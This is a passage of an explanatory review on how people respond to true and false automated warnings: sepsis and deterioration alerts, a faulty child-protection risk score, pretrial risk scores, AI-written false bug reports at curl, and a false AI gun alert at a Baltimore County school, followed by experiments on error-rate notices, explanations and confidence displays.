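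Clinicians responded far more often to TREWS, a sepsis warning system developed at Johns Hopkins. Over two years at five hospitals, it flagged 31,591 of 469,419 patient visits, including 82% of those with sepsis. About a quarter of its alerts were true. Clinicians recorded an evaluation of 89% of the alerts, and they confirmed sepsis in 38% of the patients they evaluated.

Clinicians confirmed 71% of the alerts for evaluated patients who had sepsis by later criteria. The totals imply that they also confirmed about 25% of the alerts for those who did not. This difference of roughly 45 points is close to that for the Seoul drug alerts described earlier, although the Seoul physicians followed far fewer alerts, both correct and false. Some of the apparent mistakes may be due to faults in the criteria or to doctors treating patients before sepsis had fully developed.

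When a clinician confirmed a TREWS alert within three hours, patients with sepsis got their first antibiotics order almost two hours sooner, after adjustment for other differences. But clinicians confirm alerts most readily when the signs of sepsis are obvious, and they might have treated those patients quickly without an alert. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes a "prospective multisite trial" in which TREWS reduced deaths. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* classes that research as non-randomised, so differences between patients, rather than the alerts, might also explain the reduction in deaths.

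Whether it is reasonable to override drug alerts depends heavily on how often the alerts are right. In Seoul, only 7.3% of the alerts were appropriate, so heeding all of them would do more good than harm only if ignoring a good alert were at least about 13 times as bad as heeding a bad one. In the outpatient study of drugs and kidney function, reviewers disagreed with about 71% of the overrides they examined. If the alert was right whenever they disagreed, heeding all the alerts in those cases would have done more good than harm even if ignoring a good alert were only half as bad as heeding a bad one.

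### Randomised trials of early warnings

An accurate warning may not help patients. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration* (2013), 10.4% of the patients with alerts died, compared with 1.2% of those without. Notifying a nurse about some of the patients with alerts reduced neither deaths nor transfers to intensive care. The nurses may already have known which patients were very ill, or may have had nothing further to offer them.

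Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) reported much better results in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, which tested a system that draws on what nurses already know. A worried nurse checks a patient more often and writes more in the record. CONCERN uses these patterns to estimate the patient's risk of deterioration, and updates the estimate every hour. Everyone on the patient's team sees a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name. The icon does not interrupt their work, and they can open it for details.

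The researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use CONCERN or continue usual care for a year, and analysed 60,893 hospital stays. The risk of death was 35.6% lower in the CONCERN units. NEJM Journal Watch reports death rates of 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Patients in the CONCERN units also had shorter stays and slightly less sepsis, but their risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care was 24.9% higher.

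Some of those extra transfers probably saved lives, and others may have been commission errors, in which staff moved a patient who would have recovered on the ward. The overall results don't show how many were of each kind. The death figures count only patients for whom death was the first serious event, so they leave out anyone who was unexpectedly moved to intensive care and died there. If CONCERN led staff to transfer more dying patients, part of the fall in deaths could come from this way of counting.

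The trial had no placebo arm, so some of the benefit could also be a placebo effect. Still, a true warning from CONCERN could plausibly add to what a doctor knows, because it passes on a nurse's unspoken worry that the doctor may not share. Epic's first model, by contrast, drew on suspicions that clinicians already had and sent them back to the same clinicians. Rossetti says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that CONCERN would not work without the nurses' own judgements.

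Two smaller trials covered in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* measured how quickly patients with sepsis got antibiotics. In a Thai hospital, an AI alert raised the share treated within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, although the median time fell only from 50 minutes to 46. In the other trial, with 598 emergency patients, a warning flag and an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Both analyses included only patients who had sepsis, so they can't show how many other patients received antibiotics because of a false warning.

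In July 2026 RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a hospital group in New Jersey, announced that an Epic warning system had helped reduce deaths among its high-risk patients. The system alerts a rapid response team when a patient reaches the highest risk category. Healthcare Innovation's *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index* reports that deaths among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the alerts began. The study compared patients treated before and after the change, so other improvements in care over the same period could explain part of the difference.

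Four hospitals in a Korean trial switched on a cardiac arrest prediction system at staggered times. The protocol, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, did not require them to change how staff work, so any benefit should be easier to attribute to the warnings themselves than it was at RWJBarnabas. The trial finished recruiting patients in March 2026, and the researchers expect to submit their first results in 2027.

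### A faulty risk score in child protection

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had nearly the same effect as deliberately planting errors in a live warning system. When somebody reports possible abuse or neglect to the county's hotline, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, screeners have also seen a score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculates from the family's public records. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home is 18 or higher, an investigation is "mandatory", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the case.

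For some time after the launch, database queries wrongly returned zeros for parts of a family's history. This made some scores too low or too high, though most were close to correct. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the screeners had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, and the decision on each was up to the screener.

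Screeners sent an investigator in 66% of the cases marked as mandatory, and in 57% of those that the correct score would not have marked. They did even better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent an investigator in nearly 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. Scores that were too high made little difference to their decisions outside the top range.

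Screeners who never looked at the score would have produced much the same pattern, so it is weak evidence that the screeners spotted the errors. The facts that should have raised the score were still in the call and the county's records, and could have prompted an investigation on their own.

Measuring the influence of a wrong score requires comparing cases that should have had the same score but displayed different ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues did this for cases that should have been marked for mandatory investigation. Screeners investigated them at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. In these cases, the false all-clears seem to have done little harm.

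Before the tool's launch, screeners investigated 58% of the cases that the model would have marked as mandatory. Afterwards they investigated 71%, and De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the increase to the tool. But if wrongly low scores did not make screeners less likely to investigate, it isn't clear that correct high scores made them more likely to. Working with the tool may have taught them to pay more attention to the records behind its scores.

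The recalculated score is also only a prediction, so a screener who departed from it was not necessarily wrong. When the displayed score was 11 to 15 but should have been higher, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited, compared with 15% of the other families in that range. This is some independent evidence that the screeners were right to investigate many of those whose displayed scores were too low. Nobody visited the families whose reports the screeners closed, so the number of children they wrongly left without help is unknown.

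De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that the screeners could still read the original records. The score also came without an explanation. An explanation might have exposed the missing history, but it might equally have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to read the records.

### Pretrial risk scores

In some American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a score for the risk that the defendant will commit a new crime or fail to appear. Reformers expected judges who saw these scores to jail fewer people. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite one evaluation that found no effect on incarceration and another that found a much smaller drop than supporters had hoped for. They attribute these results largely to how widely judges varied in following the recommendations.

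Albright (2019) examined judges' departures from risk scores in Kentucky bail decisions. The gap in incarceration between Black and white defendants grew after the scores were introduced. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. The judges may have known something about these defendants that the score left out, or they may have treated similar people differently because of race.

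Outcomes can settle only some disagreements between judges and risk scores. If a judge releases a defendant with a high score, the defendant's later conduct shows whether the risk was real. Jailing a defendant with a low score produces no such evidence, so researchers who study only released defendants can check a judge's lenient departures from the score but not the harsh ones.

Errors in Maryland's sentencing recommendations are a closer parallel to the fault in Allegheny County, although people made them and no AI was involved. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges were more likely to follow a recommendation that was mistakenly low for a violent offence, and they tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high. The call screeners did roughly the reverse, correcting scores that were too low well and scores that were too high poorly. Screeners may fear missing an endangered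 child more than sending an investigator unnecessarily, whereas a judge who imposes too long a sentence does direct harm.

In a randomised trial by Imai and others in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw a risk score only in even-numbered cases. Raji and Liu (2025) reanalysed the data in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* and found that the recommendations were about 54% accurate when compared with what defendants later did. A judge who often overrode such advice might have had good reason to. But a jailed defendant can't commit a new crime outside jail, so some true warnings will have looked false.

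### How often a decision-maker sees the score

Raji and Liu argue that the design of the Dane County trial could also have changed its result. The trial treated cases as separate, like patients in a drug trial, but the same judge decided all of them. Seeing a score in only half of the cases may have affected how the judge used it. People like to decide consistently, so a judge who often has to work without a score may learn to ignore it even when it is available.

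Suppose a judge would follow 20% of the recommendations they disagree with if they almost never saw a score, and 60% if they saw one in every case, with the share rising evenly in between. Suppose also that following every recommendation would raise the share of defendants who must pay cash bail by 30 percentage points. In a trial that shows the score in half of the cases, the judge follows 40% of the recommendations they disagree with, and the measured effect is 12 points. If the court then adopts the score for every case, the judge will follow 60% of them, and the effect will be 18 points.

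A trial can also overstate the effect of full adoption. A judge may be able to act on only a limited number of high-risk warnings and start to ignore the rest. Suppose a judge follows half of the unwelcome recommendations when high-risk warnings are very rare, but only 30% when every case has a score and half of the scores are high. The trial would then find an effect of 12 points, while full adoption would produce only nine. Judges may also trust the score less as they see more of it and learn of its mistakes.

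To estimate how much a judge's exposure to scores could matter, Raji and Liu used the Dane County data to simulate trials with several judges who saw scores at different rates. The estimated effect on decisions changed by up to ten times for non-white women but hardly at all for white men. These figures depend on judges responding to exposure as the model specifies. Imai and others had found no significant sign that one case influenced the next. Raji and Liu reply that Imai and others tested for effects of case order, and that this test could not have detected an effect of how often the judge saw a score overall.

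Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use a tool. They propose dividing a tool's total effect into an immediate effect, on first use, and a habituation effect, the change that comes with repeated use. A short trial would measure only the immediate effect. If an alert improves five decisions in every 100 on the first day but only one in every 100 after a year of false warnings, the immediate effect is five, the habituation effect is minus four, and the total effect is one.

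Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which compares people who have lost the tool after using it with people who never had it. This comparison would show whether using the tool had made hospital staff worse at noticing sepsis unaided. To measure all of these effects, they recommend having some people use the tool throughout, some never use it, and others start or stop at different times.

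The CONCERN trial avoided part of the problem by assigning whole units, so a nurse who stayed on one unit saw the icon for every eligible patient or for none. A doctor with patients on several units might still have seen it for only some of them. No group of staff started late or stopped early, so the trial cannot show whether the icon's influence was growing or fading by the end of the year.

### Comparison with the laboratory

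Workload weakened responses to alerts in hospitals, as it did in the chemical-plant experiments. Clinicians were less likely to evaluate a TREWS alert promptly if the system had issued many in the previous 24 hours, and they dismissed more true alerts on evening and night shifts. They were also more likely to dismiss true alerts about patients who lacked the usual symptoms. Warnings are most useful for these patients, but clinicians also have the most reason to doubt them, given what they can see for themselves.

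The cry-wolf effect is less consistent. Staff largely stopped acknowledging alerts from Epic's first model, but clinicians using TREWS who had recently dealt with an alert were 22% more likely to evaluate the next one promptly. About three in four TREWS alerts were false, a rate at which people in some laboratory studies responded more slowly. An evaluation takes little time compared with treatment, so clinicians could respond to every alert without believing it. The clinicians who kept responding may also have been the ones who liked the system from the start.

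The findings on call screeners and radiologists conflict most sharply. False scores barely changed the screeners' decisions in the most serious cases, while wrong AI suggestions misled many radiologists reading mammograms. One likely reason is that the fault in the county's scores did not affect the records, so screeners could still read about family history that a score had missed. A radiologist who doubts a suggestion can only re-examine the same image, which may be ambiguous.

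The screeners had also learned to assess calls before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who start once such a tool is in use would do as well, and suggest these workers may need specific training in using the other evidence.

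## Case reports: AI-written security reports and a false gun alert at a school

The harm a false warning does also depends on how the organisation receiving it is set up to respond. At curl, a software project, volunteers had to disprove so many false reports, many of them written by AI, that they stopped paying for reports. At a high school in Maryland, officials recognised within two minutes that an AI alert was false, but armed police still came and handcuffed a student.

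### False vulnerability reports at curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and a great many devices and online services rely on it. From 2019 the project paid a bounty to anyone who reported a real security flaw. According to LWN, a news site about open-source software, the bounty ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one.

By July 2025 the project was getting about two reports a week. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads curl, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, a much smaller share than in earlier years. He classed about 20% of the reports as "AI slop". Most of the invalid reports were therefore not obvious slop, though he suspected that AI had written many of them too.

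These reports took a lot of work to reject. A summary of Stenberg's talk *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop* describes long, elaborate reports that cited functions that did not exist, or mistook ordinary uses of a common function for flaws. Anyone can search the code for an invented function name in seconds, but a maintainer has to read the surrounding code to show that curl uses a real function safely.

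Stenberg tried several remedies before closing the bounty. A form asked senders to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned senders could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. Stenberg thought the senders wanted the money. If 1% of a person's chatbot-written reports would earn the minimum $500, each report would earn the sender $5 on average for perhaps a few minutes' work, while the maintainers would have to check 100 reports to find one flaw.

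The project closed the bounty on 1 February 2026. By then it had paid more than $100,000 for about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, Stenberg told The Stack.

### The AI findings that curl accepted

During the same months, the project was fixing real bugs that AI had found. AISLE, which sells AI security analysis, counts 24 of its proposed code changes and five published vulnerabilities in curl from the months before the bounty closed. In January 2026 Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to an interview quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Stenberg wrote in *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (2026) that by May, AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities.

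Strangers' reports then improved too. In March 2026 the project returned to HackerOne, the vulnerability-reporting platform it had left when the bounty closed. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was "not a problem anymore" after the return, although almost every report now used AI to some degree.

| Reports | Number | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| All reports, first half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% |
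| All reports, from March 2026 | More than 1 a day by May | About 15–16% |
| One AI scan of the code, 2026 | 45 | 5 (11%) |
| A visiting engineer's review, June 2026 | 22 | 1 (5%) |

Such reports can be called high quality despite a precision of 15% to 16%, almost the same as that of the imaginary engineer's scanner, because many of the others describe real bugs that do not endanger security. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg goes through the 45 findings of the AI scan. Five were vulnerabilities and 36 were ordinary bugs, so 91% pointed to a real fault. Stenberg described the visiting engineer's list in a weekly letter of 12 June 2026 and presumed it was the work of OpenAI's models. Its confirmation rate was 5%, the same as that of the reports that had driven the team to despair a year earlier, but he wrote only that the list gave the team a little more to work on.

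The workload grew even as the reports improved. A real vulnerability arrived about once every ten weeks at the rates of early 2025, and at least once a week at the 2026 rates. About 43% of reports earlier in 2026 described ordinary bugs, which leaves roughly 41% that were neither bugs nor vulnerabilities. That is about three reports a week, more than the project received in total in a typical week of early 2025. *26th May 2026* (Willison, 2026) quotes a post in which Stenberg described working longer hours than ever while "the flood keeps coming".

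### How maintainers could tell the reports apart

The use of AI was a poor guide to whether a report was true. A project that rejected every report written with AI would have lost the hundred or more good ones along with the bad, and by spring 2026 it would have been rejecting almost every report it received.

AISLE proposed code changes that a maintainer can read and test, which is more useful than a long description of a supposed flaw that leaves all the testing to the maintainer. But a specific proposal can still be wrong. One finding in the AI scan had the problem backwards, and its recommended change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The maintainers caught this because they knew why the existing code was right.

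A sender's record helps in judging a report when the sender has a reputation to protect. AISLE wants its name on its findings, so it has a reason not to submit bad ones. With anonymous senders, the project could only change the penalty or the possible reward for a false report, and it removed the reward by ending the bounty.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from closing the bounty, because AI models also became better at finding flaws during these months and the project changed platforms twice. Stenberg polled other maintainers on the social network Mastodon, and dozens of large projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, reported the same trend. Closing curl's bounty can't explain better reports at Firefox, so better AI was probably a large part of the reason. But the improvement was not universal. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* links to a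 story reporting that Google had paused its own open-source bounty because most of the automated submissions were invalid.

The confirmation rates also depend on the maintainers' judgement. In a letter of 18 April 2026, Stenberg described confirming a vulnerability and then deciding that it was just a bug. If tired maintainers wrongly dismiss a true report, it enters the figures as false.

### A gun alert at Kenwood High School

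On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating crisps with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County while they waited for a ride home from football practice. Omnilert, an AI system that scans the school's camera footage for guns, flagged what Allen was holding.

Omnilert's monitoring staff first look at the image behind each such flag and discard most flags. They send the rest to the school system's safety office, which either validates the alert and calls the police or cancels the alert. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only for information. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the police, gives this timeline.

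| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Omnilert's staff did not recognise the alarm as false, but the safety office did so at once. The principal did not know this. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, Maryland's inspector general for education found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Zooming in like this on a phone could cause someone to overlook the text saying that the alert was cancelled. The principal noticed the cancellation only after trying to reach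 the safety staff and hearing from police that they had cleared the school grounds.

The students sued Omnilert, the county and several officials in November 2026. According to the Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert*, a page by their lawyers, the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original alert, and the officer forwarded it to the police. A screenshot doesn't update if someone cancels the alert. The complaint, as described in Simpson (2026), *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, alleges that eight officers then arrived, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched all four boys. It also alleges that when they found no weapon, one officer said, "It's the Omnilert." No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

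It is doubtful that the principal showed automation bias. The evidence against the alert was on the same phone, but the design of the messages made it easy to miss. Even a small chance of a gun at a school is a good reason to call for help if you haven't seen a cancellation. The mistake was calling the school's officer directly. The rules required administrators to go through the safety office, which would have known that there was no threat.

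### What the company and the officials concluded

Omnilert maintained that its system had worked as designed by detecting a possible threat and forwarding it for people to assess. That may well be true, since a detector meant to miss very few guns will mostly flag other things. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports the inspector general's figures for two years of use. Omnilert's staff filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded required a call to the police. Out of every 10,000 flags, about 400 reached the school system and fewer than four required a call to the police.

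The lawsuit uses this to claim a false-alarm figure of more than 99%, but Matthews points out that some of the other alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The complaint also alleges that the software gave a 90% probability of a gun in Allen's case. If most forwarded alerts had similar scores, those scores were far too high, but a single score isn't enough to establish that.

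A company spokesperson blamed the error on the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The inspector general attributed it mainly to the position and angle of Allen's hand, and found no racial bias, on the grounds that the software detects objects and does not take race into account. That reasoning is incomplete, because such software can still make more mistakes about one group than another. Checking for this would require comparing its false alarms across groups. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which examining the software cannot answer.

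Soon after the incident, the school system said Omnilert had worked as intended. It later accepted the inspector general's recommendations, which included training twice a year, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and reviewing how many people receive alerts. The inspector general could not verify that staff had attended the original training, because there were no attendance records. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports a finding that the school system loses control over an alert once the police are involved.

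### Why a correct review was enough at curl but not at the school

The people who check reports at curl also control the code, so once they reject a report, nobody else will act on it. Similarly, once a clinician overrides a drug alert, usually nobody else acts on it. Checking false reports risked using up the time needed for the true ones.

Checking the alert at Kenwood took two minutes and was not the main problem. The alert had gone to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department, and any of them could miss the message canceling it. Suppose each recipient independently has a 1% chance of missing the cancellation and calling for help. The chance that at least one of the 15 does so is then about 14%. Sending alerts to fewer people would lower that risk, but it would also leave fewer people to respond if the reviewers missed a real gun.

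A police department representative had helped cancel the alert, but the precinct heard about it from the school's officer as a report of an armed person. The students' lawyers propose that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system, and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone. Either measure would make the reviewers' decision harder to bypass.

Reducing false alerts would also have made this sequence less likely, but it might have caused the software to miss guns. In another lawsuit against Omnilert, over a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025, an injured student alleges that the software failed to detect the gunman's handgun.

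This incident shows that a false alert can do harm even after a qualified person has rejected it, but one incident can't show how often such a rejection fails. The school system has received thousands of alerts, and the public heard about this one because officers pointed guns at teenagers. On 7 November 2025 another Omnilert alert led police to search Parkville High School, in the same county, and they found no weapon, according to the AI Incident Database. That search may have been a repeat of the failure, or a reasonable precaution after reviewers saw something they could not rule out. To estimate the failure rate, the county would have to count every cancelled alert that somebody later reported to the police, including those that ended without incident.

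## What helps people tell true warnings from false ones

The officials who reviewed the gun alert at Kenwood recognised within two minutes that it was false, but in many of the experiments, people followed false warnings even when they could see evidence against them. Makers of warning systems can try to prevent this by changing what people see, and reviewers and their employers can change how they work.

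A remedy improves people's judgement only if it widens the gap between the share of true warnings they follow and the share of false ones. Suppose the security engineer follows 90% of true reports and 60% of false ones, a gap of 30 points. A stern notice about errors might lower these figures to 70% and 40%. The engineer would rewrite sound code less often but leave more flaws in place, and the gap would still be 30 points. The notice may be worthwhile if the engineer was acting on too many reports, but it wouldn't help them tell true reports from false ones.

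### Disclosing the error rate

In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) had 70 adults search sonar images of the seabed for mines. A detection system drew a box around anything it classified as a mine, and it was right on 83% of the images. One setting gave 6 false alarms and 11 missed mines per 100 images, and the other gave 12 false alarms and 5 missed mines. The researchers told half the participants which setting was in use and how often to expect false alarms.

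Participants who knew the false-alarm rate trusted the system more, but they were no better at telling mines from other objects. The disclosure mainly made their behaviour steadier. When the system gave more false alarms, uninformed participants became more willing to report a mine, while informed participants barely changed. The system itself did not help much, since participants classified 81% or 82% of the images correctly with it and 84% without it once they had some practice.

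The wording of the disclosure may have made it less useful. The script gave false-alarm rates of 24% and 12% "of the trials", but these were shares of the images without mines, so the rates across all trials were half as large. The printed script also describes the setting with more false alarms as detecting fewer mines, when it actually detected more. If participants heard the script as printed, they were told the opposite of the real trade-off.

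Telling people how accurate a system was had a clearer benefit when they had overestimated it. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants read transcripts of a 1950s television game show where three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five transcripts, and only some participants knew its score.

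| AI's accuracy | Switched to the AI's guess, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% |

When people weren't told how accurate the AI was, they relied about equally on all three versions, and the worst one made them significantly less accurate than they had been alone. Telling them the accuracy prevented that loss, although people who knew that the worst version did worse than random guessing still switched to its answer in 14% of cases. It hardly affected reliance on the best version, probably because people already expected the AI to be right about three times in five.

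Knowing a system's overall error rate can therefore help people decide how far to follow it, but not which of its warnings to doubt. If only 15.5% of the engineer's reports are true, knowing this may lead the engineer to check before rewriting code, but they will still need another way to find the true reports.

### Explanations

Unlike an error rate, an explanation concerns the individual case, so it could in principle help people judge whether a particular warning is right. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested the effect of explanations with 257 medical students in China. Each student read 15 patient descriptions and divided 100 points among five possible drugs according to how likely each was to be right. The students then saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, which half of them saw with the AI's reasoning, and could revise their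 answer. The recommendations were right 73% of the time.

Explanations made students follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong, which raised their accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Overall, accuracy rose by about 3.3 points, but only because the AI was usually right. If explanations had the same two effects on warnings with a precision of 15.5%, they would lower accuracy on those warnings by about 3.2 points.

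Khanna and colleagues argue that a language model writes equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers, but that people take a good explanation as a sign that the answer is right. Explanations also made students more confident when the AI was wrong. The harm was greatest among capable students who were appropriately unsure of themselves. They gained 3.6 points when the AI was right and lost 12.4 when it was wrong, so explanations would help them on balance only if the AI were right more than about 77% of the time.

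Other experiments with medical explanations had similar results. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays with an AI, and explanations in words led them to rely on it too much. When the AI was wrong, even a factually correct explanation could mislead them.

The form of an explanation matters too. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a news report on a 2026 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, says that radiologists did best when a language model showed its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions, even though doctors are used to that format. Separate steps may be easier to compare with the image. That would fit a survey by Fok and Weld, cited in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), which found that explanations rarely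 help people and AI together do better than either alone unless they help people verify the answer.

To the engineer, the explanation "this input could allow an attack" sounds equally plausible whether or not the flaw exists. A test input that makes the program fail is much better, because the engineer can run the program on it and see whether it fails.

A general explanation of how a system works can also help people tell its correct advice from its wrong advice. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had 72 students use an imperfect aid to steer a simulated ship away from collisions. The instructions explained that the aid took account of a rule that ships should pass behind each other. Students followed 72% of the aid's correct advice to turn and 68% of its wrong advice. In an earlier experiment without this rule, the figures were 66% and 85%.

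A good remedy should produce this pattern. But the earlier experiment used different participants, and its aid did not take the rule into account, so the improvement could have come from the new aid rather than the explanation. Each student also saw only four pieces of wrong advice.

### Showing uncertainty about the case

A system can state how sure it is about each case instead of giving reasons. Pharmer and colleagues tried this in a second experiment with 56 students, half of whom saw a confidence score beside each recommendation. Students who saw the scores followed 76.2% of the correct advice and 60.6% of the wrong advice, compared with 74.5% and 51.3% for the others. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant, but the gap between how often students followed correct and wrong advice was, if anything, smaller with the scores.

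The problem may have been the confidence scores themselves. The aid was right on about 58% of the hardest problems and all of the easiest ones, but its stated confidence ranged only from 65% to 80%. A student who took those numbers literally would have trusted the aid too little on easy problems and too much on hard ones.

Percentages did not help the medical students when the AI was wrong either. In those cases, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points when the recommendation included percentages and by 3.1 points when it did not. Khanna and colleagues think the percentages left students unsure and the explanation then convinced them that the AI was right.

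A simpler approach is to tell people when to ignore the AI. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, describes a system for mammograms that researchers presented at RSNA's conference in December 2026. It sorts the AI's predictions into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain cases, and suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment for the uncertain ones. The article reports that radiologists found 95% of cancers with this system (93% in its summary), compared with 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% unaided.

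The researchers found no significant difference in specificity, the share of healthy cases that readers correctly cleared, so readers found the extra cancers without a clear increase in false alarms. But an overall measure of how well readers separated cancers from healthy cases did not improve significantly. The radiologists may therefore have found more cancers partly because they became more willing to report cancer. About a third of the unaided readers' all-clears were wrong, so cancer must have been far more common in the test than in ordinary screening. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, says larger reader studies are needed.

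*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians, all trained in the use of AI, diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a traffic-light colour and numerical rating for each recommendation. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families.

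Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The overall score doesn't show whether they rejected more of the errors or also made better use of the sound recommendations, or how much the accuracy figure and the light each contributed. The trial report describes the cues as a nudge, but the light also gave physicians new information, the opinion of three other models. The light would probably help less with errors that those models shared with ChatGPT, and Shi and colleagues found that AI models' errors overlap considerably.

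### Choosing what to show

Designers must also decide whether to show people the AI's assessment at all. Agarwal and colleagues compared several policies in their fact-checking experiment. When people made every decision, they did best if they always saw the AI's estimated probability that a statement was true. They did about as well with a display that had only three levels, like a traffic light. People made less effort when the AI was confident, but its information helped more than the reduced effort hurt.

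The most accurate policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the others to people. Showing those people the AI's assessment barely improved accuracy, because an assessment close to 50% contains little information. The experiment used GPT-4o. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best division of work between people and the AI would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

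The Google DeepMind researchers, by contrast, found that raters did best on difficult statements when they saw the AI's evidence without its verdict. The two results can be reconciled because they cover different sets of statements. Agarwal and colleagues averaged over all statements, most of which the AI could judge well, while the Google DeepMind test covered only those about which its AI was unsure. On those statements, the AI's verdict was hardly better than a guess, so raters lost little by not seeing it.

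A system can also draw attention to a case without saying what to do about it. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries. At critical moments, an AI told players the best move in some games and only that the decision was important in others. Knowing the best move helped more at that moment, but players then made more mistakes and took longer on later moves. Being told only that the moment was critical helped less at first, but it also improved the moves that followed.

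Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of a recommended move from knowing only that the moment mattered, while weaker players got less. This kind of signal also takes time to use, so it suits the engineer better than a pilot about to collide with another aircraft.

The chess signals were highly accurate, so the experiment does not show how players would have handled false ones. A false "look here" might waste only an hour of the engineer's time on checking, whereas a false "rewrite this function" could waste an afternoon and introduce a new fault. But an engineer who has no time to check will soon either treat "look here" as an instruction to rewrite the function or ignore it.

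### Notices that AI can be wrong

The easiest remedy to provide is a general notice about errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such notices in three experiments. Participants decided whether tissue samples showed an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. A supposed AI gave the right answer on 50 of 60 samples but was always wrong about one type. The table gives participants' error rates on that type while the AI was on.

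| Experiment | Notice | Errors with the notice | Errors without a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 29% |
| 1 (175 students) | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 29% |
| 2 (198 people online) | AI can be biased and make errors | about 17% | about 30% |
| 3 (243 people online) | Same as in experiment 2 | 32% | 35% |

In the first two experiments, people who saw notices that stressed error followed less of the wrong advice and did about as well as the others when the AI was right. The message that 80% of recommendations were correct contained the same information as the one that 20% were wrong, but it did not make a significant difference.

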